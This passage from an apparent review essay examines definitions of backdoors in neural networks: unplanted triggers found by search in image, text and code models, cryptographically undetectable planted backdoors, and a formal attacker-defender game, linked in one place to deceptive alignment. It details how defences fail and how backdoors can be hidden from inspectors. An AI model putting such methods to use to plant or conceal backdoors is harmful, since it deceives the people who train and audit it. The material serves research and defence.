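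| Reflection | Imitates a reflection in glass | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| SIG | Adds faint stripes | 68.65% | 73.45% |
| Filter | Applies a photo filter | 67.99% | 68.31% |
| DFST | Gives the picture a sunrise tint | 89.78% | 96.64% |

The figures for all classes are somewhat inflated, because they use the most successful of the five or six target classes tried on each network. Even so, most of the averages are far above the 10% or so that random guessing would give.

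The exception is WaNet, whose trigger warps the image. Tao and colleagues conclude that unplanted triggers of this type don't exist, because such warps don't happen in the real world. That explanation seems weak, since patches of meaningless pixels don't happen in the real world either. The search can only approximate the warping, so it may instead be bad at finding these triggers. Either way, planting matters here, because an attacker can make a warp work as a trigger by poisoning the training data.

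The definition also led to a new type of trigger. Tao and colleagues guessed that clean networks would be vulnerable to changes in an image's frequencies, meaning how quickly its brightness and colour vary from place to place. No attack in their catalogue used such changes, but their search found triggers of this kind in the CIFAR-10 networks, with an average success rate of 89.40%.

All 14 text classifiers had triggers of at most ten words that worked on more than 80% of inputs. The search found the trigger "tomatoes" using 40 sample reviews. One of the two test collections comes from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, so the word plausibly appeared with one verdict more often than the other in the training reviews. Counting how often it appeared with each verdict would confirm or rule this out.

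Adversarial training helps only partly. It trains a network on deliberately altered images with their correct labels, with a number $\varepsilon$ limiting the size of the alterations. Tao and colleagues examined five ImageNet networks trained with increasing $\varepsilon$. At the lower settings, patches within the size limit still worked on more than 70% of images. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the search found only a patch that was too large to count, but accuracy on clean images was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary network. Filter triggers worked on 20% of images at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 60% at $\varepsilon = 3$, so stronger training doesn't reliably give more protection.

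### A follow-up on models of computer code

In the most direct follow-up, Chen and colleagues looked for unplanted triggers in language models for code, using variable and function names as the triggers. They covered 44 combinations of model, task and target. They conclude that unplanted triggers are prevalent, but their results support a more modest conclusion.

For six of the 44 combinations, the reported figure is how far a trigger moves a piece of code up a list of search results. The other 38 have ordinary success rates, from 0.98% to 73.82%. Thirty are below 10% and only three are above 50%. Planted triggers reached nearly 100% on the models where Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds. A name that changes one output in fifty does not meet the uniformity condition, which requires the trigger to work on most inputs.

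The three highest rates have a different problem. They come from models that judge whether code is defective, and those models were right only 61% and 66% of the time on clean code, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It's doubtful that such models satisfy the functionality condition, and a model whose predictions are so uncertain may be easy to switch from one answer to the other.

These results suggest that the high success rates on images and short reviews may not hold for every kind of network. They don't contradict the image study, because variable names offer much less freedom than pixels, and the search may have missed better triggers.

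### Where the triggers come from

Tao and colleagues consider the dataset the main cause, with the network's design and training procedure contributing less. To test the dataset's role, they searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs at once, then tried them on five other networks. Most worked on more than 70% of images. They also trained three networks, each on a random 80% of the training images, and tested the patches found in each network on the other two. All the patches were mostly blue, and they worked on 81% to 96% of images in these tests.

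The experiments show that the triggers depend on something the networks share. That could be the dataset, but the networks also share the task and, mostly, the same broad type of design. The 80% samples are a particularly weak test because any two of them share about four-fifths of their images. A better test would keep the design fixed and change the data.

Chen and colleagues found that triggers transferred more successfully between different designs trained on the same Python code than between copies of one design trained on Python and on Java. This favours the dataset explanation, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because they found the triggers for the same-data test by searching two models together, which tends to produce triggers that transfer, but searched only one model for the other test.

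They also tested how much particular words mattered. One trigger was a long made-up variable name containing "filename", a word unusually common in code whose description contained the target word, "file". With the full name, the code appeared on average 31% of the way down the search results, and without "filename" it appeared 41% of the way down. Removing words with no such association usually had much less effect. However, the five most strongly associated words did only slightly better than random words when used as triggers themselves. Bias in the data therefore seems to contribute to these triggers but doesn't seem to be enough to create one.

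Some triggers transfer between network designs better than others. Tao and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which has a quite different design from the other image networks, and triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on it. But a trigger found on the transformer worked on 80.40% of images there and 72.40% on the ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger showed recognisable features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. Presumably any network that has learned the target class responds to its features, but the random-looking pattern works only on certain designs.

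To test the effect of the training procedure, they retrained one network while changing a single setting at a time. Smaller batches of images lowered the success rates by around 20%, and a different optimiser or learning schedule weakened some triggers, but the triggers generally kept working. Chen and colleagues found even less effect, with success staying around 40% across all settings. Both experiments tested whether an old trigger survives retraining. Neither could show that a procedure leaves the network with fewer triggers overall, because a change that disables one trigger may create another.

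### The claim of equal danger

Tao and colleagues conclude that unplanted and planted triggers are "equally dangerous". They base this partly on the success rates and partly on transfer between networks. An attacker who can't get the victim's network can search for a trigger in a public one trained on similar data and hope that it also works on the victim's.

Tao and colleagues also argue that defences built for planted backdoors do badly against unplanted triggers. STRIP, one such defence, overlays each incoming image with many clean images. A planted trigger tends to dominate whatever is mixed with it, so STRIP flags an image if the network's output hardly changes. When tested on unplanted patches aimed at all classes, STRIP kept the share of triggered images that got through below 20% on only 4 of 20 ImageNet networks. It protected none of the networks against filter-type triggers. Another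 defence, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then briefly retrains the network. It had almost no effect on unplanted patches. They explain both failures by saying that unplanted triggers exploit features the network normally uses, so the triggers don't stand out.

They also tried the procedure that Sun, Agarwal and Kolter had used to break poisoned classifiers. On a clean ImageNet network, the triggers it produced worked on only about 2% of images. This supports the claim that defenders could miss unplanted triggers, but it also shows that a method can break a poisoned network and have almost no effect on a clean one.

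Tao and colleagues tested fine-pruning more harshly than researchers usually test a repair. They searched each pruned network again for triggers, whereas researchers normally check only whether the original planted trigger still works. Abad and colleagues ran new searches on repaired poisoned networks and found triggers there too, so some of the apparent difference between planted and unplanted triggers comes from how researchers test them. Chen and colleagues reused the old triggers, and most defences still performed poorly. One defence raised the triggers' success rate on a defect detector from 37.7% to 47.1%.

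*Training with More Confidence* (2022) avoids some of these problems by comparing both kinds of trigger under one defence, a training method meant to prevent both. On average, the method cut the success rate of planted triggers by a factor of 54.83 and that of unplanted ones by a factor of only 1.75. At those rates, a trigger that worked on 98% of images would work on under 2% if it was planted and on 56% if it wasn't. In this respect, unplanted triggers look more dangerous than planted ones.

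Unplanted triggers can also go off by accident. A sensible attacker picks a trigger that is rare in normal use, but nobody has made sure that an unplanted one is rare. Chen and colleagues give the example of a search for code that reads credentials from a file. Renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure result from sixth place to second, and "filename" appears in 3.66% of the Python samples. (The query contains the word "file", so the boost is not very mysterious.)

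Planted and unplanted triggers may not be equally dangerous, because unplanted ones can be harder to exploit. An attacker needs the finished network, or a good substitute, and has to search it for a trigger. This is a small obstacle if anyone can download the network, but it can be a large one if the network is behind a company's interface. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to imitate OpenAI's GPT-3.5, found triggers in the imitation and tried three of them on the original. One worked 12% of the time and the other two failed. By contrast, someone who plants a trigger by poisoning a public dataset may never need to see the network that a company trains on it.

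Defenders can run the same search. Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network by retraining it on triggers they generated during the retraining. When they used patches, the success rate of newly found patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.07% to 91.04%. Filter-type triggers needed separate hardening. Chen and colleagues had similar success making code models unlearn the triggers they found, but they warn that any trigger the search missed would probably still work. Someone who plants a trigger may have a further advantage if no search would find it.

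An attacker who poisons the data can choose both the trigger and its effect, such as a trigger that looks like a Post-it note and makes the network classify stop signs as speed limits. Someone searching for an unplanted trigger is limited to those the network already has, and may find none for that pair of classes. In the preprint, Tao and colleagues report that their frequency search failed on two of five pairs. The patches that Reese and colleagues found by search on TrojAI's traffic-sign networks were also less reliable than the planted triggers.

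The claim that unplanted triggers are as dangerous as planted ones is reasonable when the attacker has a copy of the network and will accept any trigger and target that work, but it is too strong as a general statement. Reese and colleagues write more cautiously that unplanted triggers "can potentially be exploited, just like the deliberately planned triggers".

### Limits set by past attacks

The definition's results depend heavily on its thresholds, most clearly for the composite trigger. The planted version of this attack replaces half of the image, so the size limit allows an unplanted trigger to replace half as well. In one of the preprint's examples, the inserted half looks like part of an airplane. A person might well answer "airplane" when shown a picture that is half car and half airplane, and it isn't obvious that a network giving the same answer has made a mistake. The trigger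 satisfies the distance limit but arguably fails the condition about human perception that the limit is meant to represent. Hardening with patches or filter-type triggers left the composite trigger's success rate at 100%, as one would expect if the network is simply recognising what is in the picture.

Limits taken from published attacks also rise whenever somebody publishes a planted attack with a larger patch, so a clean network that had no valid patch yesterday may have one today. Comparisons of patch size are similarly arbitrary. Tao and colleagues argue that the VGG16 patch is easier to exploit than a planted one because it covers 0.9% of the image instead of 4.6%, but their search was designed to keep the unplanted patch small, while the attacker simply picked a size for the planted one.

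The paper states no minimum success rate either. It doesn't count WaNet's average of 31.50% as a backdoor but apparently does count the input-aware average of 57.73%, so the threshold must fall between them. If the threshold were 80%, several rows of the table would no longer count as backdoors.

The requirement that a trigger "can be found" is also ambiguous. Three existing search tools found 24, 53 and 65 triggers in the downloaded networks, all of them patches, and the new search later found 315 of all kinds in the same networks. If "can be found" means that a trigger exists, a failed search never proves that a network has no backdoor. If it means that current methods can find one, an unchanged network can acquire a backdoor because somebody writes a better search program.

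Almost every current network would have a backdoor under this definition. Tao and colleagues found at least one in each of the 54 networks they examined. The network that resisted valid patches, at $\varepsilon = 5$, misclassified more than 40% of clean images, so it might fail the functionality condition instead.

Of the four traffic-sign networks, case A has a backdoor, and case B has one if its patch is small enough and works on enough signs. Case C has one only if adding snow changes the label of most stop signs that a person would still recognise. The planted trigger in case D doesn't work, so it isn't a backdoor, but a search would probably find another trigger in that network. An honest seller who accepted this definition could hardly sign the city's warranty for any of the four networks, or for one that nobody had attacked.

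## The view that a backdoor is a secret advantage

Cryptographers have studied backdoors that give one party a lasting advantage. On their view, a backdoor lets that party control a network's output in a way that nobody else can, even with a copy of every weight. A trigger that turns up in a search of the network gives no such advantage, because anyone with a copy can run that search.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a network to decide on loans. The bank tests the network on applications it has kept back and finds the accuracy acceptable. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which small details to change, such as the last few digits of the loan amount, so that the network approves the loan.

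### An honest algorithm, a tampered one and a key

The definition involves three procedures. The honest training algorithm takes labelled data and returns a classifier $h$ that gives every input one of two labels, $+1$ or $-1$. The tampered algorithm takes the same data and returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ along with a key, which the trainer keeps. A procedure called Activate uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a slightly different input $x'$, such that

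$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The left-hand condition limits the size of the change to $\gamma$, and the right-hand one requires the label to flip. In the bank's case, $x$ is the customer's original application and $x'$ is the cleaned one. All three procedures must be efficient, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$.

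Now suppose an inspector has a test $A$ that outputs 1 for "tampered" and 0 for "honest". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right|$$

shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of $n$. A test that calls every network tampered catches all the tampered ones, but its difference is zero because it gives the same answer for the honest ones.

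The guarantee also depends on what the inspector can see. Under black-box undetectability, the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Under white-box undetectability, the inspector has the complete network, including all its weights, and still can't tell. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results of both kinds:

| Networks covered | What the inspector can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
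| Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) |
| Random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | All weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU networks, which have one hidden layer of units that replace negative numbers with zero | All weights and the training data | It is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph |

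The result for any classifier relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The tampered network has an extra component that checks for a signature in the input. An inspector who reads the weights might find this component, but couldn't produce an input that sets it off. Seeing other people's altered inputs doesn't help either, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

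The Fourier backdoor has the opposite strength and weakness. An efficient inspector can learn nothing about it from the weights, but Activate adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor in a naturally trained network can have both strengths.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorems support this for an inspector who sees only outputs, but for one who can read the weights, they support it only for the two kinds of random-feature network. The theorems are also about detecting the backdoor in the network, so somebody might still notice an altered input when an attacker uses it.

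### Four differences from adversarial examples

An input that Activate has altered looks much like an adversarial example, since a small change produces the wrong label in both cases. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the two differ in four ways.

A trainer can add a backdoor even where honest training leaves no adversarial examples, meaning that no small change to an input flips its label. If an undetectable backdoor exists for such a training algorithm, a dishonest trainer can deliver a network in which every input has a small change that flips its label, and no efficient test can tell this network from the robust one. Nobody could then reliably certify a network as robust by efficiently inspecting the finished product, however good the training algorithm was.

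They also say that only the key holder can use the backdoor, whereas anyone can exploit a natural adversarial example. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that outsiders can efficiently construct stronger adversarial examples for the Fourier networks than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The key is still hidden, but it gives its holder little advantage if outsiders can do better without it.

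The formal definition doesn't require that outsiders do worse than the key holder. A trainer could run the honest algorithm, keep a copy of the weights as the "key", and use an ordinary search for adversarial examples as Activate. If the search always flips the label within the limit $\gamma$, this satisfies the definition, and no test can detect the backdoor because the trainer changed nothing. To capture a secret advantage, the definition needs a further condition on what people can do without the key.

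A backdoor can also enter through the random numbers used in training. Suppose the bank demands a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Snoogle can comply and still plant the Fourier backdoor by drawing the random weights from a distribution that hides a key. This is more reliable than trying 100 seeds and keeping number 37. To prevent it, the bank could supply the random numbers itself, ask for proof that Snoogle drew them properly, or have several parties generate them jointly. These remedies suit a client who only rents computing power, but they don't solve the problem for one who also relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

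The remaining difference is the size of the change. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, for inputs made up of $d$ numbers, their backdoor needs a change of about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$, while a natural adversarial example needs about $\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the backdoor needs about 2.5 and the natural example about 100. But $\sqrt{d}$ comes from a geometric argument that a random input usually lies within roughly that distance of an input with the other label. The argument doesn't rule out much closer inputs with the other label, and for the Fourier networks, outsiders can evidently find better adversarial examples than the key holder's.

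### Exploitable inputs in honest networks

Bogdanov and colleagues supply the missing condition, though for a different kind of backdoor. Their networks turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar inputs usually get similar embeddings. The key is a vector $z$ that the holder can add to any input $x$ with almost no effect on the embedding, so $x$ and $x + z$ form a collision. In a sensitive system, an attacker could use collisions to create false matches or to hide a difference that the system should have detected.

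Their definition requires three things:

- Tampered and honest networks are statistically close, even given all the weights.
- With the key, the holder can start from any input and produce a second one whose output is within a distance $\delta_0$ of the original's.
- Without the key, no efficient algorithm that has all the weights can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are within $\delta_1$, except with negligible probability.

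The ratio $\delta_1/\delta_0$, which must be greater than 1, is the strength of the backdoor. If it is 1,000, the key holder can make collisions 1,000 times closer than the closest an outsider can hope to find. The main theorem is that a trainer can plant such a backdoor in any network from a class of deep networks whose first layer compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The backdoor's strength grows exponentially with $n/m$. The tampered algorithm differs from the honest one only in how it generates the random first layer.

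Statistical closeness is stronger than the kind of undetectability in the 2022 definition. It limits the total variation distance between a tampered network $\tilde{F}$ and an honest one $F$:

$$d_{\text{TV}} = \sup_{E} \left|\Pr[\tilde{F} \in E] - \Pr[F \in E]\right|$$

Here $E$ is any property a network's weights could have, including properties that no computer could check in practice. If the distance is at most 0.01 and 30% of tampered networks have a property, then between 29% and 31% of honest networks must have it too.

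Now let $E$ be the property of having a vector $z$ that produces collisions within $\delta_0$ for every input. All tampered networks have it, so $\Pr[\tilde{F} \in E] = 1$. If the total variation distance is $\epsilon$, then

$$\Pr[F \in E] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, at least 99% of honest networks also have such a vector. Bogdanov and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, writing that every model in their class contains colliding pairs that are "inaccessible to every efficient algorithm". (Strictly, the argument covers nearly every model, since it allows a fraction $\epsilon$ of exceptions.)

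A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, so there are $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, vectors whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. The first layer maps them into a much smaller space, where some end up extremely close to zero by chance. Adding one of those vectors to an image hardly changes the output. Nobody can search through $10^{236}$ candidates, but a dishonest trainer doesn't have to, because the trainer chooses the vector before generating the layer.

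The same reasoning doesn't work for the 2022 backdoors. Their undetectability guarantees only that tampered and honest networks match on properties an efficient test can check, and the existence of a key may not be one of them. It could be that every tampered network has a key and no honest network does, without an efficient test being able to tell them apart. With the signature backdoor, the honest network has no component that checks signatures, so a signature triggers nothing in it.

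In the 2026 result, the closeness of the networks is proved outright, but the difficulty of finding collisions depends on lattice problems being hard. If somebody found a fast way to solve those problems, the honest networks would still have their collisions, and outsiders might be able to find them.

### A claim about a network and a person

Every network in this class has an exploitable vector, whether or not anyone tampered with it. A tampered network differs in that somebody knows the vector. Similarly, every combination lock has a combination that opens it, and the buyer worries about whether the locksmith kept a copy. The statement "this network has a backdoor" is therefore incomplete until one adds who knows the vector.

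This changes the answer for the two identical networks from seed 37. The attacker now has a backdoor into both, because the same sticker works on both, while the honest company has no backdoor into either. That seems a better description of the danger than the historical view gives, since the honest company's customers also have reason to fear the attacker. (It assumes that other people can't easily find the sticker.)

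A backdoor in this sense can also appear or disappear while the weights stay the same. If Snoogle loses its key, nobody has a backdoor into the bank's network any more. If Snoogle publishes the key, nobody has a secret advantage, but the bank is no safer, because every applicant can now get a loan. The definition helps identify who poses a threat, but it's a poor measure of how dangerous the network is.

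The key holder also need not be hostile. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, use signature backdoors to mark a network as its owner's property, to check that users are authorised and to trace leaked copies. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the maker of a network could prove ownership by revealing $z$, which anyone could check by running the network on two inputs. Once revealed, $z$ is no longer secret, so an owner who wants to prove ownership repeatedly would need a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker without disclosing $z$. On this view, such an owner has a backdoor, but the French switch in the Gaperon models is not one, because it was planted openly and gives nobody a secret advantage.

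Sun, Agarwal and Kolter found triggers for poisoned image classifiers that work as well as the attacker's. If outsiders can do the same for the stop-sign network in case A, a strict reading of this view implies that the network has no backdoor, even though it is the standard example of one. A defender of the view could reply that the attacker has an advantage until someone else runs the search. That is reasonable, but it makes a backdoor a matter of degree, which depends on how much work an outsider needs to do to find an equally good trigger.

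### How far the theorems reach

The theorem about honest networks applies only to networks whose first layer consists of random weights that training never changes, whereas engineers usually train every layer. The later layers must not shrink or stretch the differences between their inputs by too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as they are in ordinary image files.

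The condition on the later layers excludes ordinary classifiers. A traffic-sign network is supposed to give the same label to thousands of different photographs of stop signs, so anyone can find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. Collisions indicate a problem only in networks that are supposed to give different inputs different outputs. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the city's network, whatever its history.

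Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. A simple classifier that used the network's embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints don't make a network useless. When the researchers added a scaled-up version of the key to a picture of an ankle boot, the new embedding was much closer to the original than the embedding of a different boot was. This isn't clearly misbehaviour, because the key amounts to a fixed pattern of noise, and a person might well say that a noisy picture of a boot still shows the same boot.

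The demonstration also shows how much the guarantee depends on size. The theorem bounds the distance between honest and tampered networks by roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the demonstration, $m$ is 256 and $n$ is 784, which gives 0.57. This is a weak bound because the distance cannot exceed 1.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a simple test that exploits this gap. The squares of the first layer's weights add up to slightly less, on average, in a tampered network. By the approximation in their proof, an inspector testing a 256 by 784 layer would guess correctly about 58% of the time if half of all networks were tampered with. That is well above chance, but too unreliable to prove that a supplier tampered with a network. The inspector's advantage shrinks as $n$ grows relative to $m$, though not fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

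In the strongest experimental results from Bogdanov and colleagues, the backdoored network is no longer statistically close to an honest one, as they recognise. With $n = 100$ and $m$ between 10 and 30, the key brought the first layer's output about 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best vector from three search methods. But there are only about $10^{30}$ vectors of plus and minus ones of length 100, and for a random layer with $m = 10$, the chance that any particular one does as well as the key is below $10^{-90}$. An honest layer therefore almost certainly has no such vector, so the argument that exploitable inputs exist in honest networks no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could tell the two kinds of network apart, but they leave the question open.

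The security of the Fourier backdoor is similarly uncertain. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with ordinary scientific software, but they point out that the hardness results apply as the problem grows and don't show that the sizes they tested are large enough to be secure.

Other researchers have tried to extend undetectability to networks closer to those in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) offers a proof for pre-trained image classifiers. But according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the "clean" network in that proof is the original with random noise added to its weights. The proof therefore shows that an inspector can't tell a tampered network from a noisy one. If honest suppliers don't normally add noise, the noise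 itself may look suspicious.

Bogdanov and colleagues raise a related objection to a 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues, which requires even the honest networks to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Undetectability always means that a tampered network resembles the output of some stated honest procedure, so the result matters in practice only if honest suppliers use that procedure.

### Triggers that only one party has found

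Eggen and colleagues argue more broadly that backdoors in ordinary trained networks "need not be planted, only identified". A network that distinguishes two classes must have some internal direction that separates them, and they say an attacker can use this direction as a backdoor. They tested the idea on two common designs, ResNet18 and the vision transformer. In each network, they altered the weights to strengthen such a direction, computed a matching trigger, and then tried the same trigger on a clean copy.

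| Network and change of label | Success on the clean copy | Success on the tampered copy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| Vision transformer, truck to car | 80% | 90% |
| Vision transformer, fat tissue to background | 96% | 100% |
| Vision transformer, one type of white blood cell to another | 0% | 89% |

Across all 16 combinations, the success rate ranged from 0% to 96% on the clean copies and from 85% to 100% on the tampered ones. In some clean networks, the trigger already worked so well that tampering could add little, but in others it didn't work at all. The results support the claim for certain pairs of classes rather than for trained networks in general. Tampering also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 93% to 84% in the worst case, which a careful buyer might notice.

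This probably doesn't give the attacker a secret advantage in the cryptographic sense. Eggen and colleagues accept that a capable inspector could estimate the key, because it follows from how the network separates the two classes. Someone who can estimate the key may also be able to compute a trigger. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the tampering is undetectable, and they assume that the inspector can't train a clean network for comparison.

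The same problem arises for a trigger that nobody planted. Suppose the stranger who finds the patch in case B tells no one. For the moment, only the stranger can use it. The formal definitions don't count this as a backdoor, because they require the key to come out of the training procedure. But if the important thing is who can control the network, it's hard to see why it should matter whether the stranger got the patch during training or afterwards.

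A better reason to treat the case differently is that others can repeat the search. A search like the one Tao and colleagues ran needs little data, so the stranger's advantage may last only until the city's engineers run one too. It could last for years if the stranger has a much better search method, or if nobody else has a copy of the network. The cryptographic definition sets the limit at what an efficient algorithm can find, which is useful in a proof but doesn't correspond to a particular budget or number of months.

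If Bogdanov and colleagues are right in their assumption about lattices, no efficient search can find a key in an honest network of the kind they study. Someone who produces a key has therefore almost certainly planted it or got it from whoever did. The researchers' proof of ownership relies on this. In an ordinary image classifier, someone who holds a working trigger may have found it by searching, so having the trigger proves nothing about who trained the network.

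## The view that a backdoor is a departure from a reference function

A backdoor can also be defined as a difference between the function a network computes and the reference function it would have computed if nobody had interfered. This definition requires a reference function, but no secret key or account of anyone's motives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes the idea precisely as a game between an attacker and a defender.

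### The game, move by move

The players first agree on a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that take a string of $n$ bits and return 0 or 1. For example, $\mathcal{F}$ could contain every yes-or-no classifier that networks of a certain design can compute.

1. The attacker, who knows how the defender's test works, picks an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which fixes how often each input turns up.
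2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ gives one input $x^*$, the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f^*(x) \ne f(x)\right] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*)$$

4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender must accept the first pair and reject the second.

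The defender sees the complete function and can draw more inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, labelled by that function. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if a single test lets the defender win with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

The defender judges an input together with a network. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because the undetectable backdoors of 2022 had shown that it can be hopeless to judge the network alone. In the city's case, the defender would be a monitor in the car that checks each photograph as it arrives.

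A trigger in this game is one whole input, such as a particular photograph, rather than a sticker that works on many inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that fits this better than the stop signs do. A company builds a model that screens tax returns for fraud and secretly arranges for it to pass the returns of a few favoured people.

### Why the trigger is random and comes second

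Christiano and colleagues explain the order of the moves with an example they call "existing backdoor removal". The example works with as few as eight equally likely inputs, numbered 1 to 8. The class $\mathcal{F}$ contains eight functions, each returning 1 on a different input and 0 on the other seven, and $f_5$ is the one that returns 1 on input 5. Any two of these functions differ on two inputs, so $\varepsilon$ is set to 2/8.

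Suppose the attacker picks $f_5$ and the trigger is then drawn at random as input 2. The attacker needs a function that returns 1 on input 2, and only $f_2$ does. The defender therefore receives either $f_5$ with a random input or $f_2$ with input 2, and should reject whenever the function returns 1 on the input that came with it. This rule fails if the input the defender receives, whether random or the trigger, is 5. The probability of that is one in eight, so the defender wins 87.5% of the time. With 1,024 inputs instead of eight, the defender wins 99.9% of the time.

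Now let the attacker see the trigger, input 2, before picking the original function. The attacker picks $f_2$ as the original and one of the others at random, say $f_7$, as the backdoored function. This satisfies the rules, since $f_7$ returns 0 on input 2 and $f_2$ returns 1. But the attacker has taken away the oddity at input 2 instead of adding one there. The defender receives either $f_2$ with a random input or $f_7$ with input 2. Either way, it is a function with its single 1 in a random place, plus an input that has nothing to do with it. No test can do better than a coin toss, even with 1,024 inputs, when the two functions differ on only 0.2% of them. (The full example adds a small correction for the case where the random pick coincides with the trigger, which makes the match exact.)

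Fixing the original function first would not be enough if the attacker could still choose the trigger. The attacker could start with $f_2$, name input 2 as the trigger, and hand over $f_7$ as before. If the trigger is instead drawn at random after the original is fixed, it matches the input where the original was already unusual only one time in eight, so nearly every allowed change has to add something new at the trigger.

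### When the defender can win

The main result depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. In the example it is 1, because some function labels input 2 with a 1 and another labels it with a 0, but no function labels two different inputs, such as 2 and 7, with a 1.

Write $d$ for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

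$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means "$d\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor". The confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ becomes small compared with $1/d$. Their appendix puts the best confidence between $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these are above one half. For $d = 1{,}000$ and one changed input in a million, that is between 98.5% and 99.95%.

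The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and predicts the label of the input in question from these examples alone. The sample has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the prediction usually approximates the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects if the majority label differs from the suspect function's label. When $d$ is large compared with $1/\varepsilon$, the sample is too small to determine the function. A large $d$ also helps the attacker directly, because if the class can label $d$ inputs in every possible way, flipping one of those labels produces another function in the class that is no more unusual than the original.

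The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that a neural network's VC dimension, $d$, is similar to its number of parameters. If $d$ is 10 million, the lower bound guarantees 99% confidence only when the attacker changes fewer than about one input in 15 billion. This is a worst-case figure, and ARC points out that learning usually works much better in practice than such bounds suggest, which should help a defence that relies on learning.

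The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Defence can even take much less computation than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the bits the tree read. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target confidence of 99%, the test rejects any input whose path reads 17 or more different bits. If a backdoor changes the output on very few inputs, each of those inputs must follow a long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and random inputs seldom reach the long paths of the original. The guarantee covers backdoors that affect fewer than one input in 10 billion.

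Christiano and colleagues prove that general polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, cannot be efficiently defended against backdoors, assuming that one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

In the proof, the original function $f$ is a scrambled program that uses a secret key $K$ to compute random-looking bits. To build $f^*$, the attacker makes a "punctured" key that gives the right bit everywhere except at $x^*$, writes the wrong bit for $x^*$ into the program, and scrambles the result. An intermediate program with the punctured key and the right bit shows why this is hard to detect. It behaves exactly like $f$, so the scrambling hides the difference between them. It differs from $f^*$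 only in the bit for $x^*$, and nobody who lacks $K$ can efficiently tell which value is right. An efficient defender therefore does hardly better than guessing, although one with unlimited computing power could almost always tell $f$ from $f^*$.

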